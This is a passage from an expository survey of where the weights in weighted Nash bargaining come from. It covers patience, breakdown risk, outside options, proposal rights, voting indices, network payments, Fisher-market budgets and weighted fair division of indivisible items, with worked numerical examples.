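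Groups often bargain as one party, which makes it less clear what each extra member adds. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) uses a consistency axiom and a few others to derive a family of solutions in which a group of c members has bargaining power proportional to c^α, for some constant α ≥ 0. Replication is the case α = 1, where four workers facing one employer have a weight of 0.8. With α = 0.5 their weight is 2/3, and with α = 0 it is 1/2 however many workers join.

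The choice of α determines whether people gain by merging into one party. Three people who divide 90 dollars as equals get 30 dollars each. If two of them merge and α is 0, the pair gets 45 dollars, or 22.50 each, which is less than each would have got alone. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox. At α = 1 merging makes no difference, and above 1 the pair gains. Turning a headcount into a weight therefore requires an assumption about how a party's weight depends on its size.

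### Alternating offers

The best-known derivation of unequal weights is based on patience. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two parties take turns proposing a division until one accepts. The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) presents the game and its proof.

Suppose Ruth and Omar divide a sum of money, which they value linearly. Ruth discounts the future at 5 per cent a year and Omar at 10 per cent, compounded continuously, so a dollar next year is worth δ1 ≈ 0.951 dollars to Ruth now and δ2 ≈ 0.905 dollars to Omar. They make one offer a year, and Ruth makes the first.

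Let x be Ruth's share when she proposes and y be Omar's share when he proposes. Omar accepts Ruth's offer if it gives him at least what refusing would, which is y a year later. Ruth offers him no more than that, and Omar reasons in the same way when it is his turn, so

1 − x = δ2 y and 1 − y = δ1 x.

Solving these two equations gives

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2),

which is 0.683. Omar accepts at once. Had he made the first offer, Ruth would have got 0.650.

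The argument assumes that a party carries out a threat only if it is in that party's interest to do so when the time comes. Game theorists call an outcome that meets this requirement at every stage a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Without this requirement, any division could result. If Ruth could bind herself to refuse anything below 90 dollars out of 100, Omar's best reply would be to accept 10, and the same would be true if their roles were swapped.

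With it, the division is unique. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof. Let m be the smallest share Ruth gets in any equilibrium where she makes the first offer, and M the largest share Omar gets in any equilibrium where he makes it. If Omar refuses Ruth's offer, he gets at most M a year later, so he accepts anything above δ2M now, and m is at least 1 − δ2M. If Ruth refuses Omar's offer, she gets at least m a year later, so M is at most 1 − δ1m. Together these give m ≥ 1 − δ2(1 − δ1m), which rearranges to m ≥ (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). Ruth therefore never gets less than 0.683. The same argument with smallest and largest swapped shows that she never gets more.

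### From discount rates to weights

Ruth's advantage from making the first offer shrinks as offers come faster. With monthly offers, she gets 0.668 if she goes first and 0.665 if Omar does. As the time between offers goes to zero, both shares approach 2/3.

The limit is a weighted Nash solution on any frontier with a single best point, not just on a straight line. Let the parties' discount rates be r1 and r2 and let offers come τ years apart. Write (a1, a2) for the utilities the parties get when party 1 proposes and (b1, b2) for those they get when party 2 proposes. Each responder gets exactly what it would get by refusing:

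b1 = e^(−r1τ) a1 and a2 = e^(−r2τ) b2.

Raising the first equation to the power 1/r1 and the second to the power 1/r2 turns both discount factors into e^(−τ). It follows that

a1^(1/r1) × a2^(1/r2) = b1^(1/r1) × b2^(1/r2).

The two proposals therefore have the same weighted product, with exponents 1/r1 and 1/r2, and the frontier point with the highest product lies between them. As τ goes to zero, the proposals move together and squeeze that point. Scaling the exponents so that they add up to 1 gives

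w = r2/(r1 + r2).

With rates of 5 and 10 per cent, w is 0.10/0.15, or 2/3. Only the ratio of the rates matters, so rates of 1 and 2 per cent would give the same division.

This weight depends on how one writes the utilities. Ruth ranks x dollars after t years by x·e^(−0.05t). Squaring that expression gives x²·e^(−0.10t), which ranks every combination of money and date in the same order. With this utility, both parties discount at 10 per cent and have equal weights, and the rule maximises x²(100 − x), which still gives Ruth 66.67 dollars. Binmore and colleagues note in their survey that a suitable choice of utility functions always turns the limit into the symmetric Nash solution. Squaring is harmless here because these utilities describe only how a person trades money against delay. If they also had to describe choices between lotteries, squaring them would change the preferences they represent.

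The formula also requires the cost of delay to grow with the amount at stake. Rubinstein considered parties who instead lose a fixed sum each round. If waiting costs Ruth 1 dollar a round and Omar 2, and Ruth moves first, she gets all 100 dollars. If the costs are swapped, she gets 1 dollar. With equal costs there are many equilibria, and some of them involve delay if each party's cost per round is at most a third of the total. No formula that varies smoothly with the ratio of the costs could give these results.

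Very fast offers bring a further difficulty. If two people share a discount factor above 0.99 per round and can split a dollar only into whole cents, every division can be an equilibrium, because refusing an offer costs less than one cent, the smallest possible improvement. Binmore and colleagues reply that people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than lengths of delay. That is plausible for talks that last months, but much less so for rapid haggling. At 5 per cent a year, a minute's delay on a 300,000-dollar house costs about 3 cents, which no buyer would notice. The patience formula is therefore most convincing when a refusal means a substantial delay.

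### The risk of breakdown

People also settle because talks can collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) presents two models of alternating offers, one based on time preference and the other on the risk of breakdown. Both lead to a Nash solution in the limit, but with different utilities and disagreement points.

In the breakdown model, waiting alone does not reduce either party's payoff, but after every refusal there is a probability ε that the talks end for good and each party gets its breakdown payoff. A refusal therefore multiplies each party's expected gain over that payoff by 1 − ε. This factor is the same for both parties, so the derivation above gives equal exponents. The breakdown payoffs become the disagreement point, and the utilities are those that describe choices between lotteries. Unequal risk aversion then affects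 the division through the utilities. If Ruth values money linearly and Omar's utility is the square root of his dollars, equal weights give Ruth 66.67 dollars, the same amount she got when Omar was twice as impatient.

Both forces can operate at once. Suppose that talks break down at a rate of λ per year and that a breakdown gives party i a payoff of b_i. The survey's formula puts the disagreement point at

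λ b_i/(λ + r_i),

which is the present value of refusing every offer until the talks collapse. Party i's exponent is 1/(λ + r_i). Suppose Ruth would get 20 dollars after a breakdown and Omar nothing, with discount rates still at 5 and 10 per cent:

| Breakdown rate per year | Ruth's weight | Ruth's disagreement payoff | Ruth's share of 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 66.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.600 | 10.00 | 64.00 |
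| 1 | 0.512 | 19.05 | 60.47 |
| Very high | 0.500 | 20.00 | 60.00 |

A higher risk makes Ruth's 20 dollars count for more, but it also takes away the advantage of her patience. Without the 20 dollars, her share would fall from 66.67 dollars to 60, 51.16 and then 50 as the risk rises. Raising her disagreement payoff to reflect a serious risk of collapse, while keeping the weight of 2/3 that applies only when there is no such risk, would give her about 73 dollars, far more than any row of the table.

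### Outside options

A fallback that a party can take only by leaving the negotiation has a different effect from a disagreement point. With a weight of 0.6, a disagreement point of 20 dollars raised Ruth's share from 60 to 68. Suppose instead that a third person offers her 20 dollars, which she can have only by leaving. In the limit of the alternating-offers game she still gets 60, because Omar knows that she would rather stay for 60 than leave for 20. If the third person offers 70 dollars, Omar has to match it, and Ruth gets exactly 70. Treating the 70 dollars as a disagreement point would give her 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 88.

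Economists call this the outside option principle. An outside option matters only if it is better than what a party would get anyway, and then the party gets just the value of the option. According to the survey, models of wage talks often set the disagreement point at what the parties could get elsewhere. For talks during a strike, the survey recommends setting it at what each side receives while the strike lasts.

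The principle holds if a party can leave only after refusing an offer, because the other side then always has a last chance to keep it from leaving. Shaked showed that if a party can leave right after the other refuses, as when bargaining by telephone, there are several equilibria. In some of them, a party can credibly say "this is my final offer".

It is also fragile when the parties must bargain over the outside option too. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with one item and two buyers, who might value it at 100 and 60. In each round the seller approaches one buyer, and a coin toss decides whether the seller or that buyer names a price. If nobody's behaviour depends on earlier failed talks, the price approaches 60 as everyone becomes very patient. The seller almost always sells to the higher-value buyer, who has to match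 what the other would pay. If the other buyer valued the item at only 30, the price would approach 50, which splits the 100 equally between the seller and the higher-value buyer.

If behaviour can depend on earlier talks, any price from 50 to 100 is possible. Prices below 60 arise when everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after talks fail, because the buyers then hardly compete. Prices above 60 arise when the first buyer expects that refusing would send the seller into a long, fruitless negotiation with the second. Abreu and Manea recover the principle by excluding both patterns. They require that a refusal not sharply raise a buyer's relative chance of trading, and that the seller not approach a buyer hoping that the talks fail. Both restrictions are reasonable, but a negotiator who habitually returns to the same partner would break the first.

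If the seller meets buyers at random, the range is narrower. In this example the price cannot fall below 55, and Abreu and Manea construct an equilibrium in which it is about 58.2. When the second buyer's value is below half the first buyer's, the price is always half the first buyer's value.

### The right to propose

In a bargaining game, the proposer offers the other party just enough to make it accept and keeps the rest. A party that proposes more often can therefore expect more after refusing an offer, so it demands more to accept one. *Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2005) studies a game in which the proposer is drawn at random in every round, with fixed probabilities. If anyone refuses, the talks either break down or continue with a new draw. As the risk of breakdown approaches zero, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution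 whose weights are the proposal probabilities.

The two-party case takes a few lines. Suppose party 1 proposes with probability π and a refusal ends the talks with probability ε, leaving both with nothing. Let y1 be what party 1 gets as proposer and x1 what it gets as responder. A responder gets the value of refusing, so

x1 = (1 − ε)[π y1 + (1 − π) x1],

which rearranges to

y1/x1 = 1 + ε/((1 − ε)π).

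Being the proposer therefore raises party 1's gain by a fraction of about ε/π and party 2's by about ε/(1 − π). So in moving from party 2's proposal to party 1's, party 2's gain falls by about π/(1 − π) per cent for each one per cent rise in party 1's. At a weighted Nash point that ratio equals w/(1 − w), so w = π.

For Ruth and Omar's 100 dollars, with π = 0.6 and a 10 per cent risk of breakdown, Ruth gets 64 dollars when she proposes and 54 when Omar does. She gets 60 dollars on average. If the risk falls to 1 per cent, the amounts become 60.40 and 59.40. If Ruth always proposes, she gets everything, as with a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

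In *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution* (Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski, 2010), the chance of proposing depends on who proposed last. Each party's weight is the share of turns it would have in the long run. Suppose Ruth proposes next with probability 0.8 after her own offer and 0.4 after Omar's. She would have two thirds of the turns in the long run, so her weight is 2/3, whoever makes the first offer. Strict alternation gives each party half the turns, so their weights are equal.

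People who take turns proposing in a fixed rotation also have equal weights, however many there are, so a side's total weight is proportional to its number of people. If three people on one side and two on the other divide 100 dollars this way, the larger side has three fifths of the turns and gets 60 dollars, as in the replicated bargain.

Patience and proposal rights combine by multiplication. If party 1 proposes with probability π and the parties have discount rates r1 and r2 instead of a risk of breakdown, the same calculation gives

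w/(1 − w) = (π/(1 − π)) × (r2/r1).

With π = 0.6 and rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the ratio is 1.5 × 2 = 3, so w is 0.75. If Omar proposed twice as often as Ruth, that would exactly offset her greater patience, and their weights would be equal.

These results depend on what the parties can offer. In Rubinstein's game, they can propose any allocation. *Walrasian bargaining* contrasts this with a procedure whose outcome approaches the competitive market price. Neither relative patience nor the frequency of offers affects this limit, so the division depends only on what the parties own and want.

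With three or more people, the results also require each person to behave the same way whenever they face the same situation. In an example of Shaked's without this requirement, three people take turns proposing a division, which takes effect only if the other two accept it. If a dollar in the next round is worth at least half a dollar now, every division is the immediate outcome of some equilibrium.

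### Voting rules

Laruelle and Valenciano model committees that look for an agreement everyone accepts, although the voting rule would let a smaller group impose one. A member needs the support of a winning coalition to make a proposal, so the voting rule affects each member's chance of proposing and therefore the weights. If the solution satisfies Nash's axioms and gives no gain to a member whose vote never matters, it must be a weighted Nash solution whose weights depend on the voting rule. With one further axiom, each member's weight is their Shapley–Shubik index, the share of possible voting orders in which their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

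Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs more than 50 to pass. The first member needs one of the others to win, and the other two cannot win without the first. If members join a coalition one at a time in random order, the first member's vote completes the majority in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others' votes does so in one. The weights are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the member with 49 votes has the same weight as the member with one. These are also the proposal probabilities if whoever completes the majority makes the proposal.

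With only two members, the index gives equal weights if both must agree, and weights of 1 and 0 if one can decide alone.

The requirement that everyone accept is essential. In an older model by David Baron and John Ferejohn, a simple majority is enough. Each of three equal members can then expect about a third of the total if the talks continue, so the proposer gives a third to one colleague, nothing to the other, and keeps two thirds. If all three had to accept and lost little by waiting, each would get close to a third.

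### Simultaneous demands and a suspect arbiter

In Nash's 1953 game, both parties name their demands at the same time. If the demands are feasible together, each party gets what it demanded, and otherwise both get the disagreement payoff. Every division on the frontier is an equilibrium. For example, if Omar demands 10 of the 100 dollars, Ruth's best reply is 90, and if Ruth demands 90, Omar's best reply is 10. Nash removed this ambiguity by assuming slight uncertainty about which demands are feasible. Each party then raises its demand until the value of another dollar equals the extra risk of failure times what it stands to lose. The extra risk is the same for both, so both stand to lose the same amount, and each demands 50 dollars.

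In a 1991 model that Anbarci and Sun describe, Hans Carlsson assumed that parties make small errors in their demands and that a fixed rule divides whatever they leave unclaimed. That rule determines the weights. When utility is linear, each party's weight is the other's share of the unclaimed money, because a party that would get more of that money anyway gains less by raising its demand. Suppose that Ruth and Omar are dividing 100 dollars, and that 40 per cent of any unclaimed money goes to Ruth and 60 per cent to Omar. If Ruth demands another dollar, she gives up 40 cents of unclaimed money, so she gains only 60 cents. Omar gains only 40 cents from another dollar. Balancing these gains against the same extra risk that the demands will exceed 100 dollars gives Ruth 60 dollars and Omar 40.

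An arbiter's suspected bias affects the weights more directly. Suppose that incompatible demands usually leave both parties with nothing, but that an arbiter occasionally steps in and imposes one of them. The chance of this is small and falls as the demands move further apart. Both parties believe that the arbiter would impose Ruth's demand with probability q. Once the arbiter steps in, another dollar in Ruth's demand is worth q dollars to her on average, and another dollar in Omar's is worth 1 − q to him. As arbitration becomes less likely overall, their demands approach a division with weights q and 1 − q. The parties' belief affects the division even if the arbiter is unbiased or never steps in.

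Weights can also come from uncertainty about the parties themselves. In the setting Harsanyi and Selten studied, each party may be one of several types, and the exponents are the probabilities that the other side assigns to those types. Binmore and colleagues derive this in their survey from Nash's game, for equilibria in which all types of a party make the same demand. Suppose Ruth and Omar are splitting 100 dollars. Ruth values money linearly, and she thinks it equally likely that Omar does too or that his utility is the square root of his dollars. If x is Ruth's share, the rule maximises log x + 0.5 log(100 − x) + 0.25 log(100 − x), which gives her about 57 dollars. The probabilities on each side add up to 1, so neither party has more weight overall. Ruth gets more than half because Omar might be the type that cares less about each further dollar.

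### Tolerance and fighting strength

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, base the weights on psychology. Weber's law says that people notice a change in a stimulus only if it exceeds a fixed fraction of the stimulus, such as 2 per cent of a weight they are holding. They assume that each party treats a utility loss of up to a fraction k of its baseline as acceptable. They also assume that the two parties' acceptable ranges coincide, so that the lowest utility party 1 accepts is the one it gets at party 2's baseline, and likewise for party 2. With k1 and k2 as the fractions, this gives

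b1 = (1 − k1) a1 and a2 = (1 − k2) b2,

where (a1, a2) is the division at party 1's baseline and (b1, b2) the one at party 2's. These are the equations of alternating offers with 1 − k in place of the discount factor. For small fractions, the range shrinks to the weighted Nash solution with

w = k2/(k1 + k2).

If Ruth tolerates losses of 2 per cent and Omar tolerates losses of 3 per cent, Ruth's weight is 0.6, and they both accept any split of 100 dollars that gives Ruth between 59.5 and 60.7 dollars.

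The law has strong support for weight, loudness and brightness, and experiments have extended it to the sense of time and number. That people treat concessions in a negotiation the same way is a further assumption. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan defend it by observing that people negotiating over a house may ignore differences as large as a month's salary. This makes a tolerance for small losses believable, but a weight of 0.6 requires the ratio of two tolerances to be stable, which the example does not show.

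Esteban and Sákovics's *Endogenous bargaining power* instead derives the weights from what each party would get in a conflict. Suppose two siblings dispute an inheritance of ten euros, and a lawsuit would leave them with 2 and 1 euros and spend the other 7 on lawyers. Neither would accept less, so they can settle those 3 euros at once and argue only about the remaining 7. They can then settle what each would get from a lawsuit over the 7, and so on. If a lawsuit always leaves them with 20 and 10 per cent of the amount in dispute, they settle 3 euros, then 2.10, then 1.47, and their total shares approach 6.67 and 3.33. On a straight frontier this is the weighted Nash solution with weights in the ratio of the payoffs from conflict.

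The equal-weight Nash solution with a disagreement point of (2, 1) gives 5.50 and 4.50. The stronger sibling does better under Esteban and Sákovics's solution because strength counts again at each step. That is sensible if the siblings can bind themselves to each partial settlement and sue only over the rest. If a lawsuit would reopen everything, the later steps are no longer justified, and the fixed disagreement point describes the situation better.

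### Equal patience and unequal weights

Applied economists often cite the patience result to justify unequal weights. Anbarci and Sun object that this justification usually conflicts with models of job search and of trade with money. For simplicity, firms and workers, or buyers and sellers, discount the future at the same rate in these models, so the patience formula would give equal weights. Allowing different rates would remove the conflict but make the models very hard to solve. Anbarci and Sun add that Rubinstein's game has no fixed end, so every meeting between a firm and a worker would open a potentially endless negotiation inside a model that already runs forever.

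Their reply is a game with a few moves and no discounting, adapted from one by Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson. Party 1 proposes a division. Party 2 answers with another division and a probability p. The game continues with probability p, and otherwise both get nothing. If it continues, party 1 chooses between party 2's division and its original division scaled down by the factor p^((1 − w)/w). The only equilibrium outcome is the weighted Nash solution with weight w.

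With w = 0.6 the exponent is 2/3. If Ruth opens by asking for 80 of the 100 dollars, Omar's best answer is to propose 60 for her and continue with probability 0.65. Her own proposal, scaled by 0.65^(2/3) ≈ 0.75, is then also worth 60 to her, so she takes his. On average she gets 0.65 × 60 = 39 dollars. She does better by asking for 60 at the start, which Omar accepts.

The game removes the contradiction about discount rates, but it does not explain the weight. The weight w enters through the exponent, and nothing in the parties' circumstances explains why a refusal should scale Ruth's proposal by p^(2/3) rather than p. Proposal rights explain more. Firms and workers with the same discount rate can still have unequal weights if firms make more of the offers, and the weight then corresponds to something observable in principle. Proposal rights also help interpret models in which firms post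 a wage that workers can only accept or refuse. Anbarci and Sun point out that the outcome of these models is the weighted Nash solution with the firm's weight equal to 1, which is also the weight of a party that makes every offer.

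## Weights as entitlements, budgets and payments

Patience, proposal rights and headcounts produce weights that nobody chose. A network operator, a market or a court can also set the weights, and w then represents what a party pays, has to spend or is entitled to. The formula stays the same, but the reason to accept its result depends on which of these w represents.

### Payments for capacity

In Kelly's 1997 model of a network, each user decides how much to pay per unit of time, and the network uses the payments as weights. Suppose two users pay w1 and w2 dollars for a link with 100 units of capacity. The network maximises w1 log x1 + w2 log x2, where x1 and x2 are their rates, so user 1 gets the fraction w1/(w1 + w2) of the link. Both users pay the same price per unit of capacity, (w1 + w2)/100 dollars.

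Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, set out Kelly's account of how much a user should pay. Let U(x) be the value in dollars that a user puts on a rate of x. A price-taking user, who treats the price μ as fixed, chooses the rate that maximises U(x) − μx. It buys capacity until another unit is worth exactly its price, so U′(x) = μ. Its payment is the rate times the price, which gives

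w = x U′(x).

Suppose a rate of x is worth 16√x dollars to user 1 and 12√x dollars to user 2. One more unit is worth 8/√x to user 1 and 6/√x to user 2. At a price of 1 dollar per unit, user 1 wants 64 units and user 2 wants 36, which exactly fills the link, so they pay 64 and 36 dollars. No other division of the link has a higher total value, because both users value one more unit at 1 dollar and each further unit is worth less than the last. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that such a price exists whenever every user's U is smooth, increasing and concave.

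The network needs only the payments, not information about what the capacity is worth to anyone, and each user needs to know only the price and its own U. Massoulié presents this as one of two standard justifications for proportional fairness, the other being Nash's axioms. The two lead to different divisions here because payments make each user's share depend on the strength of its demand. If the users bargained over these utilities with equal weights and no payments, Nash's rule would give each of them 50 units, because the factors 16 and 12 only change the units of utility.

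They also make the weights depend on circumstances. Suppose a rate of x is worth 36 log x dollars to user 2 instead. User 2 still buys 36 units at a price of 1 dollar, but it now pays 36 dollars in total at any price, because it buys x units when the price is 36/x. If the link grows to 328 units, the price falls to 50 cents. User 1 then buys 256 units for 128 dollars and user 2 buys 72 units for 36 dollars, so user 1's weight rises from 0.64 to 0.78. An operator who kept the old weights would give user 1 only 210 units and lose some of the total value.

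A user who pays twice as much gets the same rate as two users combined who each pay the original amount. This is Kalai's replication argument applied to payments instead of people. Crowcroft and Oechslin tried to build it into Internet software in *Differentiated End-to-End Internet Services using a Weighted Proportional Fair Sharing TCP* (1998). An ordinary sender using TCP, the Internet's standard protocol for controlling sending rates, adds one packet to the data in transit on every round trip and halves the total when it detects a loss. Their version, MulTCP, imitates N connections. It adds N packets per round trip and cuts the total by 1/(2N) after a loss, since only one of N separate connections would have detected it.

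In Crowcroft and Oechslin's simulations, a MulTCP connection with N between 1 and 2 got about N times the normal rate. For larger N, most variants of TCP never got more than about 2.5 times the normal rate, because a burst of losses can stall one connection where N separate ones would mostly keep going. A variant with more detailed loss reports still got about N times the normal rate up to about N = 10. Crowcroft and Oechslin also saw a problem with enforcement, because an operator who measures a flow's rate at one congested link can't tell which N the sender is using. A second congested link may be slowing the flow down.

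### Users who anticipate the price

Treating the price as fixed makes sense for one user among thousands. When there are only two, each can see that a higher payment also raises the price of everything it buys. If C is the capacity, an extra dollar from a user with rate x buys only (1 − x/C)/μ more units, so the user stops paying more when

U′(x)(1 − x/C) = μ.

Each user marks down the value of another unit by the share of the link it already has, so the larger user understates its demand more. In the example with 16√x and 12√x, the rates move from 64 and 36 to about 54.8 and 45.2, and the payments fall from 64 and 36 dollars to about 26.80 and 22.10. The operator therefore loses about half its revenue, while the total value of the link falls only from 200 dollars to 199.12.

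The loss can be larger, but Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that it never exceeds 25 per cent of the highest possible total value. The worst case has linear utilities, because replacing each user's U by a straight line with the same slope at the equilibrium leaves the equilibrium unchanged and can only increase the percentage loss. Let the capacity be 1, and suppose one user values each unit at 1 and ends up with a share d. If very many small users divide the rest, each of them must value a unit at about 1 − d. The total value is then d + (1 − d)², which is lowest at d = 1/2, where it equals 3/4, compared with 1 if the first user received everything.

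With only two users, the second gets all the rest, and the total is d + (1 − d)²/d. Its lowest value is about 0.83, so two strategic users lose at most about 17 per cent. The largest loss occurs when one user values a unit at 1 dollar and the other at about 41 cents. Giving the first user all 100 units would maximise total value, but that user gets only about 71.

The 25 per cent bound extends to networks where users bid separately for each link, but an equilibrium may not exist there. Suppose every user's route crosses a narrow link and then a wide one. The wide link never fills, so some user is always paying for capacity there that it can't use and would do better to cut its bid. But if all the bids on that link fell to zero, nobody would get through. Johari and Tsitsiklis restore the equilibrium by letting users request capacity for free on any link where nobody else is paying.

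An operator can also remove the loss by selling users tickets at different prices, as Ma, Chiu and colleagues show in *Price Differentiation in the Kelly Mechanism*. Each user gets a share of the link equal to their share of the tickets. For the best division to be an equilibrium, each user's ticket price must be proportional to the capacity that user does not get, so the prices in the example are in the ratio 36 to 64. User 1 then buys 64 units and user 2 buys 36, and each pays 23.04 dollars.

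With two users, total payments are always equal at the best division, so the operator doesn't need to know the utilities. If one user pays more in total, that user values another unit more than the other does, and the operator should lower that user's ticket price. However, the larger user pays less per unit, which the smaller one may reasonably resent.

### Budgets in a market

Kelly's users can keep any money they don't spend. Suppose instead that A and B receive budgets of w and 1 − w in tokens that have no use outside one market. The items in the market are divisible, and each party values a bundle at the sum of its values for the items in it. Each party spends all its tokens on whatever gives it the most value per token, and prices adjust until the parties buy exactly what there is. This is called a Fisher market. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that the resulting division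 maximises the weighted log objective, with the budgets as the weights.

To see why, start from the division that maximizes w·log v1 + (1 − w)·log v2, where v1 and v2 are the parties' utilities. If A gets slightly more of an item that it values at a, this objective rises at the rate w·a/v1. If B values the same item at b, the rate for B is (1 − w)·b/v2. Let the item's price be the higher of the two rates. Neither party holds any part of an item for which the other's rate is higher, because handing that part over would raise the objective. So every item A holds costs w·a/v1 and gives A v1/w units of value per token. No other item gives A more, because no price is below A's rate, so A holds only its best buys. The values of A's items add up to v1, so they cost w·v1/v1 = w in total, which is A's budget. The same argument applies to B.

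The heirs' estate of a field, a block of shares and a stock of wine gives these prices:

| A's budget | Field | Shares | Wine | A buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.36 | The field and a third of the shares |
| 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.36 | The field and the shares |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | The field and the shares |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | The field and the shares |

Up to a budget of 0.64, the prices stay the same and A's extra tokens buy more of the shares, until it has all of them. At 0.75, A gets 120 units of value per token from the field and the shares but would get only 40 from the wine, so it spends its extra tokens on the items it already has and drives their prices up. B has fewer tokens to spend, so the price of the wine falls. A starts buying wine only when its budget passes 0.9, where all three items give it 100 units per token. The division stays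 at (90, 50) for all weights from 0.64 to 0.9 because A buys the same items and only pays more for them.

If the tokens were dollars, A would keep the difference. The plateau therefore depends on the budgets having no other use, and it will seem odder to a reader who thinks of the weights as real money than to one who thinks of them as claims on this estate alone.

### Entitlements to divisible items

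Heirs, investors and districts often have unequal claims that they did not buy in a market. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, give the example of three investors who paid 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the cost of a shared facility. The investor who paid 3/5 can object if she values her share of its use at less than three times either of the other shares. Weights can also represent merit, eligibility or group size.

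Two properties make such claims precise. A division is weighted proportional if each party, by its own valuation, gets at least its weight's share of the whole estate's value. It is weighted envy-free if each party's value for its own bundle, divided by its own weight, is at least its value for any other party's bundle divided by that party's weight.

When items are divisible and values add up, the weighted log rule is both weighted proportional and weighted envy-free. It is weighted proportional because, on any convex set, it gives each party at least its weight's share of its maximum utility, which here is its value for the whole estate. It is weighted envy-free because of the market prices. A gets v1/w units of value per token from its own items, and no item gives it more. B's bundle costs 1 − w tokens, so it is worth at most (1 − w)v1/w to A, which is the condition for A not to envy B.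 The same argument works for B.

The guarantees are minimums, and how far the parties exceed them depends on how much their tastes differ. With a weight of 0.6, A gets 84 from the estate, but if both heirs placed the same value on each item, A would get exactly the guaranteed 60.

A party has weighted envy when it gets less per unit of weight than another party, even if it wouldn't want to swap. Suppose two people with weights of 3 and 1 get two coins and one coin. The first has weighted envy because 2/3 is less than 1/1, but would lose a coin by swapping. With two parties, weighted envy is the same as getting less than one's weighted share of the whole, since whatever one party lacks the other has. With three or more, weighted envy-freeness is a stronger property than getting at least one's weighted share.

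### Items that nobody can split

When two heirs must divide a single house, neither property can hold. Researchers therefore look for divisions that come within one item of them. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues propose two versions. The strong version requires that a party's weighted envy disappear after some single item is removed from the other's bundle. The weak version is also met if the envy disappears after a copy of such an item is added to the envious party's own bundle.

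They prove that the weighted Nash rule always meets the weak version. For two parties, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose party 1 values its own items at a and party 2's items at T. Among party 2's items, choose the one that costs party 2 the least per unit of value to party 1, and let s be party 1's value for it. The item then makes up at most the fraction s/T of party 2's utility. Moving it to party 1 can't raise the weighted product, so

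(1 + s/a)^w × (1 − s/T)^(1 − w) ≤ 1.

Bernoulli's inequality says that (1 + z)^r is at least 1 + rz when r is at least 1. If party 1 has the larger weight, applying this with r = w/(1 − w) to the first factor gives

(T − s)/(1 − w) ≤ a/w,

which is the strong guarantee. If party 1 has the smaller weight, applying it to the second factor gives

T/(1 − w) ≤ (a + s)/w,

which is the version with a copied item. So only the party with the smaller weight can miss the strong guarantee.

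The weighted Nash rule misses the strong guarantee in simple cases. Suppose A and B divide 12 identical coins with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Their exact shares would be 10.8 and 1.2 coins, and the rule gives them 11 and 1. B's coin counts as 1/0.1 = 10, while A's bundle without one coin counts as 10/0.9 ≈ 11.1, so B still envies A. Removing a coin from a party with a weight of 0.9 barely changes its weighted total. The strong guarantee would require 10 and 2, which is further from the exact shares, so this failure is as much a reason to question the guarantee as the rule. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues concede that the strong version can demand too much when the weights are far apart.

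Both inequalities also imply that a party falls short of its weighted share by less than its value for a single item held by the other. The weighted Nash rule therefore always satisfies weighted proportionality up to one item when there are two parties. With three parties, the rule can violate this property, as Chakraborty and colleagues prove in their study of picking sequences. Suppose three heirs with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 divide three coins. The weighted Nash product is zero if any heir gets nothing, so the rule gives each heir one coin. The first heir's weighted share is 2.4 coins, so even a second coin would leave that heir short.

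The rule also tends to give each party one item when there are only two parties, though the shortfall is smaller. If two heirs must divide two equal houses, the rule gives them one each even at weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The first heir is then 0.98 of a house short, which is just within the bound. For an estate with a few large items, a guarantee "up to one item" can therefore be worth very little, and a lottery or a cash payment is a better remedy. A lottery that gives the first heir both houses with probability 0.98, and otherwise gives each heir one, matches the exact shares on average.

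#### How much one item should count

Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021), in *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited*, trace the conflict between these guarantees to how they adjust for weights. The guarantees allow envy up to the value of one item, divided by one party's weight. Dividing by the envied party's weight corresponds to removing the item and protects parties with small weights, while dividing by the envious party's weight corresponds to copying the item and protects parties with large ones. The paper mixes the two using a number x between 0 and 1, where x = 1 means pure removal.

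For every x, some division always meets the guarantee, but for any two different values of x, there are cases where no division meets both guarantees. With three identical items and weights of 4, 1 and 1, x = 1 requires giving each party one item, while x = 0 requires giving all three to the first party, whose exact share is two. The weighted Nash rule also gives each party one item in this example, but for every x, there are cases with identical items where it fails the guarantee.

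Several simple procedures do better for a chosen x. The parties pick items one at a time, and the next pick goes to the party with the smallest (t + 1 − x)/w, where t is the number of items it already has. This always meets the guarantee for that x. At x = 1 the procedure is Adams' method for allocating parliamentary seats, at x = 1/2 it is Webster's, and at x = 0 it is Jefferson's. Adams' method divides the 12 coins 10–2, and the other two divide them 11–1.

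With two parties, these picking methods share the weighted Nash rule's guarantee that a higher weight never lowers a party's utility, though they lose it with three. The better reason to prefer the Nash rule between two parties is efficiency, because people who take turns picking can miss a trade that both would like, and the weighted Nash rule never does.

#### Items that a party either wants or doesn't

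The rule works best when each party values every item at 0 or 1. Suksompong and Teh (2022) prove in *On Maximum Weighted Nash Welfare for Binary Valuations* that, with such values, a version with fixed tie-breaking never makes anyone worse off when an item is added or better off when another party joins. Under this version, no group can make all its members better off by lying about what they want, and a computer can find the division quickly. With general values, the rule lacks all four properties.

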